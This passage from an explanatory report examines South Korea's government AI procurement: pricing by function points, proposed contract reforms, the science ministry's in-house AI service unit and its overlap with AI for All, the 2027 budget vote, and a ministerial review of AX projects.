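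The standard pricing method makes this harder. Korean agencies price software by function points, which roughly measure how many things a program lets its users do, such as fill in a form or look up a record. A chatbot may need only a box for the question and a box for the answer, so it gets few function points, however hard it is to make the answers reliable.

Maintenance contracts mostly cover fixing faults. But an AI adviser can run without faults and still give last year's tax rules. It needs new data, regular tests and sometimes retraining, so the agency has to keep paying for improvements after the project officially ends.

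Song Ho-cheol, head of Cruon AI, complained that agencies care more about formally completing a project than about the quality of the service. Song also thought the rigid rules discouraged companies that understand AI from bidding. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association said the state's contract rules are still designed for construction, goods and simple services. Son added that the agencies often lack expertise and that many projects to replace large systems end in lawsuits.

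#### The proposed remedies

Officials from the interior and science ministries agreed at the debate that the rules needed to change, but did not promise any specific reform.

| Proposal | Intended effect | Ministries' response |
|---|---|---|
| A trial before the main contract | The agency finds out early whether the AI works well enough | Needs more study |
| Lighter penalties for honest failure | Companies can attempt difficult projects without fearing punishment | Needs more study |
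| A fast track for AI | Budget approval, feasibility checks and bidding take less time | Budget changes need agreement between ministries |
| New rules for prices | The price reflects the quality and difficulty of the work | Needs agreement between ministries and more cost data |
| More private investment | Companies finance, build and run some services | No specific response reported |

A compulsory trial would work best with a fast track, because it could add another year if the agency had to request separate money for it. The trial would also need the protection for honest failure. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to propose only targets they were certain to meet, and the agency would learn little.

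The science ministry's request for more data is reasonable, since a bad new pricing rule could be as harmful as the old one. Kim Kuk-hyun, who heads the ministry's software policy division, wanted to collect examples from government and business and introduce changes in stages. The ministry could start by publishing what each of its own 28 public AX projects cost, how accurate the system was and how much work it needed after delivery.

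Lee Joo-hee, who hosted the debate, said the task was larger than expected. Lee thought parliament should first work out what to change in the State Contracts Act and then adjust the detailed rules. This would require the president's office and several ministries to cooperate. Lee later criticised the low spending on AI safety.

### Calls for the state to buy Korean AI

Faster procurement would also help Korean AI companies, since a small company may not be able to wait four years for its first public contract. In reactions to the 2027 budget collected by Kim Dong-won, several people wanted the government to do more to create a market for Korean AI.

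Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru called on the government to create early demand and to judge the AI budget by how many companies grow because of AI and how much economic value they produce. This would be a better test than the amount spent, although it is hard to tell whether a company that received a grant would have grown without it.

Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, wanted more long-term investment and a fairer distribution of the money. If the government concentrates on quick results, large companies and research institutes may get most of the money. Pressure to spend the budget by the end of the year could have the same effect, because large organisations can usually start sooner.

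The government broadly agrees that it should help create demand. After a meeting of ministers in May, it promised to focus on the use of domestic AI, and it has other measures to help companies find public-sector customers. But these measures do not remove the delays in ordinary procurement. Public bodies also need to be free to reject a Korean product that does not work well, or the policy will help suppliers but hurt the people who use the service.

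### The in-house AI service unit

The government can avoid slow contracts by employing its own developers, who can change a service as soon as they find a problem, without negotiating a new price. The science ministry set up its in-house AI service unit for this purpose in July 2026. Kim Se-woong, a former vice president of Kakao, leads it.

The unit expected to fill only seven of its 26 specialist posts, most of which pay less than the private sector. An industry source told Seo Hyo-bin that people would need a strong sense of duty to accept such terms.

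The budget for salaries also looks too small. The unit's operating budgets for 2026 and 2027 together include 686 million won for staff. That is enough to pay seven people about 98 million won each for one year, or 26 people about 26 million won each. Unless the ministry pays some of the staff from another budget, it could not have afforded to fill all the posts.

#### Overlap with other services

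The National Assembly Budget Office found that several government AI services resembled each other, naming the AI secretary, AI for All and the planned civil petition platform. It considered the public service agents in AI for All the closest match to what the in-house unit was developing.

AI for All's proposed budget is also about 37 times that of the in-house unit. The government's 2027 proposal gave AI for All 250 billion won, as Seo reported in September, and the unit 6.77 billion won. Companies would receive public support to build assistants for AI for All while the ministry's own developers worked on something similar.

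Kim Jang-kyom, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, called the unit a waste of tax money and demanded that parliament remove the unit's entire 2027 operating budget. Kim wanted the government to plan and connect the ministries' AI projects instead of insisting on developing AI itself. Ko Byoung-chul's objection that government chatbots compete with Korean AI companies could also be raised against the unit.

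The government justifies the unit by saying that direct development will improve public services and make administration more efficient. This explains why it wants its own developers, but not why they should build a service that resembles AI for All. The seven people might be better used connecting government systems to the companies' assistants or checking the quality of contractors' work, where a small group of good developers could make a large difference.

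The government presented its plan for the unit to the council of chief AI officers in March, four months before setting up the unit, so poor communication between ministries does not fully explain the duplication. The council exists partly to coordinate such projects, but its members either did not consider the overlap a problem or did not prevent it.

#### What parliament decided

On 17 November, a budget subcommittee postponed its decision on the unit's 6.77 billion won. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, but the unit's final allocation does not appear to be public. The science ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, but the unit's share is less than 0.1% of that, so the unchanged total is weak evidence that the unit's money was approved.

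The way parliament handled postponed items may explain why the result is hard to find. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that these items went to a smaller group of negotiators that keeps no minutes, and that the leaders of the two largest parties then settled the budget in a closed meeting (Cho Jung-hoon, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The president's office welcomed the agreement and praised parliament for meeting the legal deadline.

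### Bae's review of the ministries

At the science ministers' meeting on 29 May, ministers considered the review of every ministry's AX work that Bae had promised in April. They checked progress, technology and data in ten areas and discussed problems with the projects and possible improvements, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The government then promised to use the one-stop support plan to simplify how ministries run AX projects and to make the projects faster and better. It also wanted some early successes to encourage other projects. But the published account of the meeting contains no ministry scores, list of delayed projects or spending figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bae found serious problems or whether any ministry had to change its plans.

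The review also came too early to measure many results. The national projects had only begun receiving their GPUs in April, and the ministries had not yet announced the AX Sprint winners. In May, Bae could usefully check whether a ministry had usable data and a realistic plan, but not whether many people used the finished service. A second review would be more useful if it compared each project's schedule, payments and number of users.

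Some researchers had broader doubts about whether the government was keeping its promises. In June, *AI가 과학을 집어삼켰다* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) collected criticism from staff at state-funded research institutes. One complained that the government had increased the research budget without a specific enough strategy for spending it. Another thought Bae was acting as a minister for AI and neglecting the wider duties of a deputy prime minister.

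The science ministry replied that AI's prominence was unavoidable because it affects research, industry, education and government. It pointed to a record research budget and a 17% increase for basic research, and said it was carrying out reforms step by step, including phasing out a funding system that makes research institutes depend on winning individual projects. These are real decisions, but most of them concern money and plans, while the researchers were asking when they would notice a difference in their work.
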